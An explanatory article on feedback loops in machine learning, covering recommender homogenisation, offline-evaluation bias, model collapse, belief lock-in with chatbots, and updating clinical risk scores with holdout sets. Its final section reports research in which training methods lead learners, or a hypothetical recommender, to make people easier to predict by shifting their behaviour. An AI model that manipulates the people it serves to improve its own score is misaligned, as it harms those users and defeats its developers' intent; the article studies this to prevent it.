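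Both ways of pairing users are reasonable, as Winecoff and colleagues accept, but they measure different things. A recommender gives similar lists to users it rates as similar, so pairing people by its ratings probably selects those whose choices it has made more alike. Pairing by true preferences shows whether people who really are alike end up with the same items. Chaney and colleagues also reported results for randomly paired users, which do not depend on either way of measuring similarity. In those results too, every recommender except the random one made people more alike than ideal recommendations did, and popularity ranking had the largest effect.

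Other simulations are hard to compare with this one. In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) reviewed 15 simulations of recommenders and related systems and found that 12 were built independently. Those that studied "filter bubbles", in which people see an ever narrower range of content, each used a different definition of the term. Some simulations may therefore only appear to disagree. In one by Aridor and colleagues, for instance, recommendations stopped each person's choices from narrowing over time but made different people's choices more alike.

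### Wider baskets, narrower markets

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) separate these two kinds of variety in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. They used about a million real Amazon purchases, made by 2,191 people across 1,561 product categories. They trained seven kinds of recommender on the first six months of data, then simulated two years of shopping, retraining the recommenders every month. The simulated shoppers took each item either from a list of 20 recommendations or from a set of products they already knew about, and the researchers varied how often the shoppers used the list.

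As the shoppers relied more on recommendations, each person's purchases spread more evenly across categories. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of unevenness, fell by 11% to 35% depending on the recommender. But for most recommenders, demand across the whole market became more concentrated, and collective variety fell by up to 28%.

The two results are compatible. Suppose four shoppers each buy ten items from a different favourite category. Each basket is narrow, but sales are split evenly across the four categories. If a recommender then leads every shopper to buy five items from their favourite category and five packs of vitamins, each basket becomes more varied, while vitamins go from nothing to half of all sales.

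The effect depended heavily on the recommender. When shoppers always followed the recommendations, LightGCN, which learns from the network linking buyers and products, recommended only the 20 most popular categories. The average overlap between shoppers rose by as much as 110%. NeuMF, a neural network, reduced the overlap by up to 33% and left collective variety roughly unchanged. It also predicted purchases most accurately of the seven recommenders, so a shop might not have to give up accuracy to avoid concentrating demand.

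Some of the gain in individual variety may come from how the simulation represents unaided shopping. Two fifths of the products that shoppers considered on their own came from their past purchases, so relying on recommendations would tend to weaken a habit that the researchers had built into the simulation. The people who bought least showed almost no gain. The researchers also treated each category as one item, so their results can't show whether shoppers converge on the same brand. Because they did not vary how often they retrained the recommenders, most of their results show the effect of following recommendations rather than the extra effect of retraining on the resulting purchases.

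### Evidence from real shoppers and listeners

Field experiments partly support this account. Barlacchi and colleagues cite controlled experiments at an online retailer by Lee and Hosanagar (2018), who found that recommendations based on other customers' purchases increased the variety of what individuals bought but reduced variety across the market. They also cite experiments with the opposite result for individuals, including one on Spotify in which recommendations narrowed what people listened to. The results may depend on what people would have chosen without recommendations, since a shopper who buys the same few products every month has more room to branch out than a keen listener does. Such experiments are usually too short to show the effects of many rounds of retraining.

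The Music Lab study, published in 2006, ran a feedback loop with real people, although it used a simple download count instead of a trained model. Salganik, Dodds and Watts gave participants 48 unfamiliar songs to sample and download. They divided the participants into nine separate "worlds". In eight of these, people saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song, and in the ninth they saw no counts. Downloads were spread less evenly across songs in the worlds with counts, and different songs did well in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of downloads, as a popularity recommender would.

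However, the songs people liked most when they saw no counts tended to recover. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) followed an earlier reanalysis in comparing the first and second halves of the Music Lab data. In 15 of the 16 worlds with counts across two versions of the experiment, later downloads matched the songs' underlying appeal more closely than earlier ones. In the ordered lists, the average correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.66. Strong preferences can therefore correct some of the distortion if people still come across the songs they would like, but a personalised site prevents this when it stops showing someone that type of song.

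### Testing a new recommender on old clicks

Before replacing a recommender, a site usually tests the new one on stored data. It hides some past clicks or ratings and checks whether the new model would have ranked those items highly. Chaney and colleagues point out that this test favours models that resemble the old one, because the old recommender influenced which items people saw. Much academic research has the same problem. For example, the widely used MovieLens ratings come from a site that recommends films.

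Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) show in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* how a few heavily promoted items can determine the result of an offline test. They compared two recommenders on about 200,000 MovieLens ratings, using a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model ranks films people liked near the top.

| Ratings used in the test | Model A | Model B |
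|---|---|---|
| All ratings together | 0.373 | 0.369 |
| The 99% for less exposed films | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| The 1% for the most exposed films | 0.695 | 0.418 |

Model A is better overall by a statistically significant margin, but model B is significantly better on 99% of the ratings. Model A's lead comes from a handful of films that the site had shown to many people. A significance test can't detect this, because it checks whether the gap could be due to chance, not whether the data represent people's tastes.

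Jadidinejad and colleagues propose grouping the ratings by how likely the old system was to show each item, scoring the models within each group, and averaging the scores, weighted by group size. Model B then scores higher, by 0.351 to 0.344. MovieLens has no ratings of randomly chosen films, so the researchers couldn't use it to confirm that B is the better model. They tested the method on two other datasets, one of songs and one of coats, in which people had also rated random items. They ranked 104 models by the standard test and by the new method, then compared both rankings with the one from the random items. Agreement was higher with the new method than with the standard test, by 14% for the songs and 40% for the coats.

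A site can get the same kind of check by showing some visitors a few random items and using their responses only for testing. A poor film suggestion harms a visitor much less than a randomly approved loan can harm a borrower.

### Correcting for past recommendations

Krauth and colleagues try to remove the distortion during training. Their method, the causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL), builds on the weighting used for patrols and loans. It gives a viewer's rating of a film more weight if the system was unlikely to recommend that film.

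Simple weighting fails if an item has no chance of appearing in some rounds, and this happens all the time on sites that don't recommend the same film to a person twice. CAFL handles it by assuming that people would respond to a recommendation in the same way whenever they received it, so a rating from one round can stand in for the rounds when the film was unavailable. In the simplest case, the system makes one recommendation per round. Let N be the number of possible pairings of a viewer with a film, s the round in which a film appeared, t the current round, and p the probability that the system would make that recommendation in round s. The weight on the resulting rating is:

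W = N/(N − s) × [(t − s) + (N − t) / ((N − s + 1) × p)]

If a system has ten films to recommend to one viewer and chooses at random from those it has not yet recommended, every rating has the same weight, 10, so the formula changes nothing. If the film recommended first instead had a 50% chance of being chosen, its rating has a weight of 4.7 after four rounds. If it had only a 2% chance, the weight is 36.7. After nine rounds the two weights are closer, at 9.1 and 14.4, because the viewer has rated nine of the ten films and the order hardly matters.

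To use CAFL, a site has to know the probability of each past recommendation, given what the system had learned by that time. The site can get this from logged probabilities or stored copies of the old models, but not from clicks alone. As with loans, weighting can't make up for cases that had no chance of entering the data, so CAFL requires each film to have had some chance of reaching each viewer in at least one round. It also assumes that recommending one film does not affect how people rate another.

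In simulations, CAFL predicted preferences better than ordinary retraining. In one test with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, it reduced the mean squared error by 9%, from 2.00 to 1.82, while the best earlier correction reached 1.90. Training on ratings of randomly chosen items was still better than CAFL in most of the other tests.

In a simulation based on MovieLens, feedback made users' recommendations more alike, and CAFL reduced this effect. But in the simulated setting that Chaney and colleagues designed, CAFL made recommendations more alike than ordinary retraining did. So did training on random ratings, which means that feedback had not caused the similarity there and had, if anything, reduced it. An earlier preliminary test by Chaney and colleagues found that weighting reduced similarity, but they measured the overlap in what users chose, while Krauth and colleagues measured the overlap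 in what the system recommended.

A better estimate of people's tastes may not make recommendations more varied, because people may have a lot in common or the model may be too simple to tell them apart. A site that wants variety should therefore measure it directly. CAFL also does not account for the possibility that recommendations change people's tastes, which a later section covers.

### Language models that learn from generated text

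Developers train large language models to predict the next word in mostly human-written text. People then publish text that the models generate, and developers collect some of it from the web to train the next model. In the most extreme version of this loop, each new model learns only from the output of the one before.

Shumailov and colleagues, who introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 and published a fuller account in *Nature* in 2024, describe how repeated training of this kind makes models worse. Rare material disappears first. Suppose an unusual expression occurs in one document in a thousand, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly generates 1,000 documents. The chance that none of them contains the expression is 37%. If none does, the next model has no example to learn from, and the expression is lost for good. Over ten rounds, the chance of losing it rises to about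 84%, even if every model copies the frequencies in its training data perfectly. An expression that occurs in one document in ten would almost certainly survive.

Earlier experiments mostly assumed that generated text replaces the original. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with adding each new batch to the existing data. The researchers trained a series of small language models, starting with short children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of stories, and the researchers trained the next from scratch on either that set alone or all the stories so far. Error on the original kind of story rose with each round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they kept all the stories.

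Having more data explained only part of the benefit. In another test, the researchers replaced the old stories but generated enough new ones each time to match the size of the growing collection, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. The "original" stories were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows how well small models preserve a source, but not how well they preserve human writing.

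A simple linear model helps explain the difference. A model that learns from another model's output inherits its error and adds about as much error as the first model had. If each round's data replace the previous round's, the error after n rounds is n times that of the first model. If all the data are kept, the second batch makes up half of the training data and adds a quarter as much error, and the third makes up a third and adds a ninth. The total error is the first model's error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table applies this reasoning to the three ways of using the data.

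| Number of rounds | Replace the old data | Replace them with ever larger batches | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The figures are multiples of the first model's error, and those in the last column are upper limits. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) also supports keeping the original data together with all later batches.

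A model's output can get meaningfully worse even if its error stays within a limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the same comparison on a model that generates pictures of faces. Keeping the original photographs greatly slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details like glasses. Uncommon features could therefore disappear while the average error rises only slowly.

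*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It compares training on a mixture of real and generated data with training on the same amount of real data alone, and proves for a simplified model that the mixture gives worse results unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. The harm is generally greater for larger models when the generated data differ a lot from the real data. This is compatible with the earlier result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who studied whether errors grow without limit over many rounds. Keeping the original data can prevent that growth without preventing a lasting loss in performance from the generated data.

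Much of the later argument has been about what counts as collapse. *Position* (2025) rejects the idea that collapse is inevitable once the share of real data falls towards zero, because errors can stay bounded when data accumulate. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites earlier work that found eight definitions in use. The strictest counts any increase in error as collapse, while another requires that a model handle common cases but fail on rare ones. The face generator avoided runaway error but may have collapsed under both definitions.

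The evidence suggests that developers should keep a dated archive of text from before language models were widespread and continue to train on it. They should also test each new model separately on rare material, such as minority dialects or uncommon diseases, where the losses are likely to appear first.

### When people and models learn from each other

Experiments on model collapse leave out the people who read the generated text. Readers may adopt a model's phrases and opinions, so the model may influence even the text they write themselves. An archive of older text can't show how people's views would have developed without the model.

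*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulates 100 authors who get writing help from a shared model. Variety in their writing falls at first and then levels off. It falls faster, and to a lower level, when the model also retrains on what they write. Personalising the model to each author preserves more variety. In one set of runs, the final measure was 0.057 with no personalisation and 0.171 with full personalisation.

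Prompts also affect how varied a model's ideas are. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), 830 ideas from people contained 196 distinct combinations of features, while the same number from a model with its default settings contained 85. When the model reasoned step by step in the roles of different ordinary people, it produced 240. Models can therefore produce more varied ideas than they do by default, but users have to ask for variety or developers have to build it in.

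People might also settle on false beliefs, which is a greater worry than uniform style. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) examine this in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, where "lock-in" means that a belief becomes dominant and persists. In their mathematical model, many people and one AI system try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person regularly gets new evidence of their own. The AI learns from what everyone believes and reports the combined view back to them.

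People double count their own beliefs when they treat the AI's view as independent evidence, because that view already includes those beliefs. Let N be the number of people plus one for the AI, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. If the AI's confidence rises by one unit, each of the N − 1 people becomes more confident by λ₂. When the AI then learns from them, its confidence rises by a further (N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

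If that product is below 1, the echo fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows with each cycle until it outweighs all new evidence, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, the product reaches 1 when both weights are 0.1. With a million people, weights of 0.001 would be enough, though Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to give less weight to each opinion in a larger group. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of its users.

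Qiu and colleagues then simulated discussions of four contentious topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play both 100 people and an authority that summarised their opinions and reported them back to the group. On every topic, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion.

Simulated people may be more easily led than real ones. Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab experiment with 13 language models, using lyrics instead of recordings. When the models could see earlier recommendations, their choices shifted from their independent judgements about nine times as far as people's did with randomly ordered lists, and about four times as far with lists ordered by popularity. Unlike the human groups, the models did not reliably return towards their independent preferences. The more capable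 models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result for lists ordered by popularity. The tasks differed too much for an exact comparison, but a group of small models is probably a poor guide to how quickly people would converge.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the hypothesis is right, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward when users get a new version trained on more recent human data.

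The first prediction had mixed support, as variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The second had stronger support. The trend turned downward after all three version changes in the data, although some other measures of variety gave weaker or conflicting results for one of the changes. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users to check whether the downturns came from a change in who was using the site. All six estimates pointed towards less variety after an update, but only two were statistically significant.

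These results fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. A new version of a model differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from newer data, and a change in its style or abilities could alter what people ask. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops". *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared WildChat with conversations on Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found such large differences between their users that WildChat results may not hold for the average chatbot user. It also found that individuals tend to stick to their habits, even while the population shifts towards the behaviour of its most active users.

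As of 2026, no one has directly tested the lock-in hypothesis, though its mechanism is clear. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments, run either by chatbot companies or by outside researchers using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, much as Powermeter altered search results. An experiment with such an extension could show whether a model's answers narrow people's ideas. To test the whole loop, a developer would also have to retrain one copy of the model on those people's later messages and another copy without them, then compare how the two affect new users.

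## Updating a model whose warnings people act on

Hospitals, schools and job centres use risk scores to decide whom to help, so they want people with high scores to do better than predicted. When the help works, the warnings look mistaken in the next data set.

Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of an emergency hospital admission in the coming year. The hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%, and the treatment halves the risk, so 20 of the 100 have an emergency admission instead of 40. If the hospital simply retrains the model on these records, which researchers call naive updating, the new model predicts a 20% risk for similar patients. These patients fall below the threshold, so they get no treatment and 40 in every 100 have an emergency admission.

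The 20% figure is correct for patients whom doctors treat because of the old score. It becomes wrong when the hospital replaces the old score with the new one. Checking the new model against the latest records would not reveal the problem, because the model fits those records well.

An updated score can even be worse than no score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with ASPRE, a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood pressure disorder of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. In its deliberately exaggerated example, a group of women has a 60% risk under ordinary care, in which doctors already give some of them aspirin. Once the score flags the group, nearly all of them get aspirin and the risk falls to 2%. The retrained score is therefore 2%. Reassured, doctors prescribe less aspirin than before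 the score existed, and the risk rises to 70%.

### What repeated updates do

If the hospital in the first example retrains every year, its model predicts 40%, then 20%, then 40% again. Every two years, there are 60 admissions per 100 such patients, instead of the 40 there would have been if the hospital had kept the first model.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can happen without a threshold. The paper assumes that a higher score leads to more treatment, which lowers the risk, so a high prediction in one round produces a low one in the next. Only one prediction would stay the same from round to round. If each extra point of predicted risk near that value lowers the real risk by a point or more, the predictions end up alternating between two values. If the response is weak enough, they swing above and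 below that value before settling on it.

Suppose doctors treat a share of the 40% group equal to twice its predicted risk. The first model leads them to treat 80% of the group, and the risk falls to 24%. The second model predicts 24%, so they treat only 48% and the risk rises to 30.4%. With further updates, the predictions settle at 28.6%, and 57% of the group gets treatment. The resulting model is stable and accurate, but more patients have an emergency admission than under the first model because fewer get treatment.

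A more accurate model can make the problem worse because it directs treatment to the right people, which changes their outcomes more and makes the next data set more misleading. Liley and colleagues prove that measured performance can fall from one update to the next even when the fitting method improves. They warn that an institution might then reject an update that uses a better method.

Naive updating can also hide the cause of a risk. In another of their examples, a score correctly links a drug to emergency admissions, and doctors respond by taking patients off it. The next model is trained on data in which these patients were on the drug when the hospital calculated their scores, but few of them had an emergency admission. It therefore underestimates the drug's danger, and doctors may prescribe it again.

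### Accurate warnings that lead to worse care

A high score can also lead doctors to do less, as when they withdraw treatment because a model predicts death. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) addresses this danger.

Suppose that 30% of a group of cancer patients survive with intensive treatment and 10% survive without it. A model correctly predicts 30% for the group. Doctors decide that this is too low to justify the side effects, so they withhold the treatment, and survival falls to 10%. The model may now appear better at separating patients who will live from those who will die, because its low-scoring group does worse than before. Retraining on the new outcomes lowers the prediction to 10%, which seems to confirm the doctors' decision.

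Comparing predictions with outcomes at each level of risk is more informative. If a model was well calibrated before deployment and nothing else has changed, helpful warnings should make actual risks lower than predicted. In the first example, the hospital predicted 40 admissions and recorded 20. If the predictions still match the outcomes perfectly, the warnings have made no difference on average at any level of risk. A hospital that treats every loss of calibration as a fault may try to fix a model that is working. But drift from outside could also cause the gap, so the gap alone does not prove that the warnings work.

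### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Schools that warn about dropout also hope to prevent it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Wisconsin's system used more than 40 facts about each pupil, and the state's education department maintained that its predictions could lead to help that keeps pupils in school. It is hard to tell whether the predictions raised graduation rates, because records of what schools did with the scores are missing.

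*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites a 2017 experimental study by Faria and colleagues in which early-warning systems reduced chronic absence and course failure. These reductions could plausibly help more pupils graduate, but they are not evidence that more did.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used nearly a decade of data and models from the Wisconsin system to examine what risk scores contribute. In the version published in 2025, they question how much individual predictions add where inequality largely determines who drops out, even if the predictions are highly accurate and effective help exists. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that in highly segregated Wisconsin, data on whole schools or districts identify likely dropouts just as reliably and give the state a more practical way to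 improve graduation rates.

The feedback loop would remain even if the state directed help to whole schools. If the state pays for tutors at a struggling school and fewer pupils drop out, the next model may predict that few would drop out even without the tutors. But the state could more easily record which schools received money than what each teacher did for each pupil, and that record would help it correct the next model.

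### Recording and modelling the treatment

Before correcting a score, an institution has to decide what the score should mean. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, take it to be the risk under ordinary care without the score. This can differ from the risk without treatment, since doctors treat some patients on their own judgement. If the hospital wants the untreated risk, it can proceed as follows:

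1. Save each patient's features at the time of scoring, the score, the treatment that followed and the outcome.
2. Train a model to predict the outcome from the features and the treatment together.
3. Score new patients by entering "no treatment" and reading off the predicted risk.

In the first example, this would return 40% instead of 20%, but only if the records include comparable untreated patients. If doctors treated all 100, the records contain no such patients. If they treated 70 and left out the 30 who looked healthiest, whose risk was 25%, the model would learn 25% unless the records showed what the doctors had noticed. For this reason, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against using people who were scored but not treated as a ready-made comparison group.

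Chislett and colleagues doubt that most British healthcare settings could record treatments in enough detail. Even a complete record might not show how much a score influenced a surgeon's decision to operate, and the hospital would need to know that to estimate the risk under ordinary care.

Liley and colleagues suggest that an institution could instead fix in advance what staff do at each score. It would then know which treatment each patient was supposed to get, and could account for that when it next updates the model. But doctors would lose their discretion, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that in the UK a score that prescribes treatment falls under the rules for medical devices. A rigid rule also leaves no untreated patients with high scores for comparison.

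Sometimes the best choice is not to update a model. Scotland's SPARRA score estimates a person's risk of an emergency admission in the next 12 months, and family doctors can use it to plan extra care. The health service ran version 3 from 2013 to 2023 without retraining it, but recalculated everyone's score each month from their latest records. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024), the paper on version 4, reports that a model trained on data up to May 2014 did not become less accurate across five test dates from 2015 to 2017. But doctors had access to version 3 scores throughout this period, so the test cannot show what patients' risks would have been without any warnings.

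In earlier work on the Scottish score, several of the same researchers proposed giving each patient the higher of the old and retrained scores. In the first example, this would keep the prediction at 40%. But the score could never fall below the old one, even if a new vaccine lowered everyone's risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say the method does not work in general.

### Keeping a holdout set

With a holdout set, the hospital doesn't need to reconstruct what doctors did. It picks some patients at random and gives their doctors no score, but these patients can still receive any treatment. It then trains the next model on them alone. If it held out 100 patients from the 40% group, about 40 would be admitted under ordinary care, and the new model would learn a risk of about 40%. With so few patients, the estimate could easily be off by ten points, and a larger holdout set would make it more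 precise.

A larger holdout set makes the next model more accurate but leaves more people without a warning. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues choose the size that minimises the total harm:

Total = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

N is the total number of people in the holdout set and the group that will use the updated score, n is the number held out, and k₁ is the average harm to a person without a score. The average harm to a person with a score is k₂(n), which falls as n grows because the model has more data to learn from.

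Suppose that N is 100,000 and that 10% of people have a bad outcome without a score. A perfect score would reduce this to 8%, and a score trained on n people gives a rate of 8% plus 20/n. The table shows the expected number of bad outcomes.

| People held out | Bad outcomes in the holdout set | Bad outcomes among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 8,820 | 9,020 |
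| 5,000 | 500 | 7,980 | 8,480 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 7,380 | 8,380 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 6,480 | 8,480 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 4,020 | 9,020 |

The best size is 10,000. Holding out 2,000 people does as much harm as holding out 50,000, which is why Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise choosing a size on the high side when in doubt. In this example, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so for 10 million people it would be 100,000, or 1% instead of 10%. A national health service can therefore hold out a much smaller share of its patients than a single hospital can.

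The researchers applied their method to ASPRE, assuming 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, or about 400,000 pregnancies between updates. They did not have the original patient data, so they used published figures and synthetic data made to resemble it. They estimated that the best holdout set would have 10,271 women, about 2.6% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval of 8,103 to 12,438. A more flexible method gave a holdout set of 13,313 women but predicted almost the same number of pre-eclampsia cases over five years, 8,164 compared with 8,172.

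They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a holdout set does better than naive updating or keeping the old model if the population is large enough and updates are frequent enough. The proof requires that the warnings affect outcomes and that risks also drift for other reasons, since otherwise the hospital could keep its first model.

A holdout set also works only if its members get ordinary care. Doctors who use the score for most patients may learn to guess the others' scores and treat those patients accordingly. To prevent this, a health service can hold out whole clinics, so that each doctor works either with scores or without them.

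### Who goes without a warning

For ASPRE, the paper gives two estimates of the rate of pre-eclampsia without the score, 2.2% and 2.35%, and its total implies a rate of about 2.04% among women with the updated score. The 10,271 women held out would therefore have roughly 17 to 32 more cases than if they had been scored. The other 390,000 would have about 630 to 1,230 fewer cases than with no score. The harm also comes before the benefit, because the holdout set provides the data for a score that only later patients will use, so a woman held out during her only pregnancy would not benefit from it.

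Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be unethical not to use a holdout set, because without one everyone gets an inaccurate score. Chislett and colleagues accept that this can be true for the population as a whole, but point out that doctors also have a duty to each patient. The usual justification for a medical trial, that nobody knows which treatment is better, does not apply here, because withholding a score known to improve care puts the patient at a disadvantage, and a hospital has no reason to use a score that doesn't improve care.

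Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices but produces worse data, because people who volunteer differ from those who don't. Holding out randomly chosen clinics treats everyone at the same clinic alike, but it makes care depend on where people live, and the chosen clinics may not represent the country. Choosing individuals at random gives the best data, but it works properly only if patients aren't asked for consent, and a patient who knew a score was available might reasonably expect to get one.

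Chislett and colleagues judge each case by how soon and how badly a missing score could hurt someone. They consider a holdout set easier to defend for SPARRA, since an emergency admission within a year is rarely imminent and the score is only one of many things a doctor considers. The Epic Sepsis Model is at the other extreme. It recalculates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff. Sepsis can kill quickly, and these patients are too vulnerable to give meaningful consent. Chislett and colleagues say that withholding the alerts, with or without consent, would be a "gross violation" of research ethics.

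This leaves a gap in the most serious cases. When a warning can do more to save a life, withholding it is harder to justify, but the warning also distorts the next data set more and an inaccurate update can do more harm. If a hospital can't justify withholding warnings, it has to keep the old model, record treatments well enough to model them, or accept a less accurate score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend planning how to update a score before anyone starts using it, while these choices are still open.

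### The trade-off between changing people and learning from them

Job centres use similar scores to decide who gets help finding work. A centre might predict which newly unemployed people will still be out of work months later and offer job training to those at highest risk. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well a model from a pilot at a few centres would work across the country if its predictions change the people in the pilot, everyone else, or both.

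There is a proven upper limit on how much larger the model's error could be in the wider population than in the pilot. One part of this limit shrinks as more people take part in the pilot. Another part grows with the share of participants whose data change in response to the predictions, so enlarging the pilot does not reduce it if that share stays the same. Repeated retraining can make this second part larger, and if people and models respond strongly enough to each other, it grows exponentially with the number of rounds of retraining.

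To illustrate the result, the researchers used German employment records for 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. With 95% confidence, the model's error in the population would exceed its error on the training data by no more than 0.3, of which 0.29 came from those changes and 0.01 from the limited sample. If the error on the training data were 0.4, this guarantee would allow an error of up to 0.7 in the population, while a model that always predicts 50% has an error of 0.69.

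A real application would need the model's predictions, which the records do not include, so the calculation treats every change as a response to the model. In a second exercise with 41,585 people, the researchers simulated training between 1% and 50% of them, starting with those at highest predicted risk, and assumed that everyone trained found a job. The guarantee became weaker as more people received training. This shows how much the error could grow, though the actual increase might be smaller.

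The limits are so cautious because the theory assumes very little about how people respond. In the worst case, two opposite things happen at once:

- **The pilot fulfils the predictions.** For example, staff at the pilot centres might give up on people with high risk scores, who then stay unemployed, so the model looks accurate.
- **The wider population defeats them.** Elsewhere, staff might give people with high scores effective training, so they find work and the same predictions turn out wrong.

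An institution that knows more about how people respond can do better than these limits suggest. If a hospital knows that it treated all 100 patients and that treatment halves the risk, it can infer from 20 admissions that the risk without treatment was 40%. Learning is difficult when responses change the risk by an unknown amount, which is why records of treatment are so valuable.

Rodemann and colleagues also find that data from people the model has influenced can be useful. The first model in a series of retrainings has the strongest guarantee, because later ones are trained on distorted data. But the later rounds show how many people respond to predictions, which helps to estimate the response when the model is used more widely.

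Suppose a pilot with 1,000 people runs for three rounds, in which 50, 30 and 40 people respond. If the job centre used only the largest number, it could be 95% confident that no more than about 6.1% of the wider population would respond. Using all three rounds lowers this limit to about 4.6%, a tighter guarantee for the first model. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because the calculation counts the rounds as 3,000 separate observations although the same 1,000 people take part each time. It also assumes that people elsewhere respond about as often as those in the pilot. The theory leaves out changes from other causes, such as a recession, so the job centre cannot rely on its first model indefinitely.

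## When a model can lower its error by changing people

The job centre's model may change who finds work, but its training doesn't reward it for this, because retraining fits the model to records that already exist. Other training methods score a model on data that people produce after reacting to it. A model trained this way can lower its error by predicting people better or by making them easier to predict.

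In the earlier coin example, the most accurate forecast made the coin more lopsided, but someone had to calculate that forecast on purpose. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that an existing training method can find this kind of solution without anyone intending it.

A news site might score its recommender by how well it predicts clicks. If readers with extreme views are easier to predict than moderate ones, the site can raise its accuracy by promoting inflammatory articles that drive the moderates away. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present whenever the behaviour would improve the score. They call the incentive hidden if training would never lead the model to act on it, and revealed if enough training would. A recommender trained only on whether it predicted the latest click isn't rewarded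 for changing who visits next month, so the incentive stays hidden. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive even if the site still scores the recommender the same way.

### How an outer loop reveals the incentive

Krueger and colleagues designed two very simple environments, which they call unit tests, to check whether a training method reveals such an incentive. In one, the learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current and previous moves.

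| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but a learner that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers trained the learner only on its current reward, so it should defect. Despite its name, cooperating is the unwanted behaviour, because it stands for changing the environment now to get better scores later.

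In the other test, the learner forecasts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. If it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. The false forecast adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next round easier.

Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners often failed when trained with this outer loop and a large population. Failures were more common when replacements were more frequent.

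Ordinary training rewards each move separately, but the outer loop selects learners after a series of moves. A learner that happens to cooperate improves its own later rewards, so the outer loop copies it. A company that runs several recommenders for months and keeps the most successful one does much the same by hand.

Removing the outer loop is not a complete safeguard. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward to expect from each move, failed in three of five runs without an outer loop, cooperating 80–90% of the time. The learner seldom changed its move, so its records mostly showed the same move twice in a row, which made cooperation look as rewarding as defection.

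### Swapping learners between environments

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues move each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another learner benefits from its cooperation.

Suppose half the learners always cooperate and half always defect. Without swapping, the cooperators average 0 and the defectors −0.5, so the outer loop copies the cooperators. With swapping, each learner follows a cooperator half the time and a defector the other half. The cooperators now average −0.5 and the defectors 0, so the outer loop copies the defectors.

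In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was in small populations with frequent replacements, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. A website could try something similar by regularly moving visitors between competing versions of its recommender, so that no version keeps the audience it has shaped.

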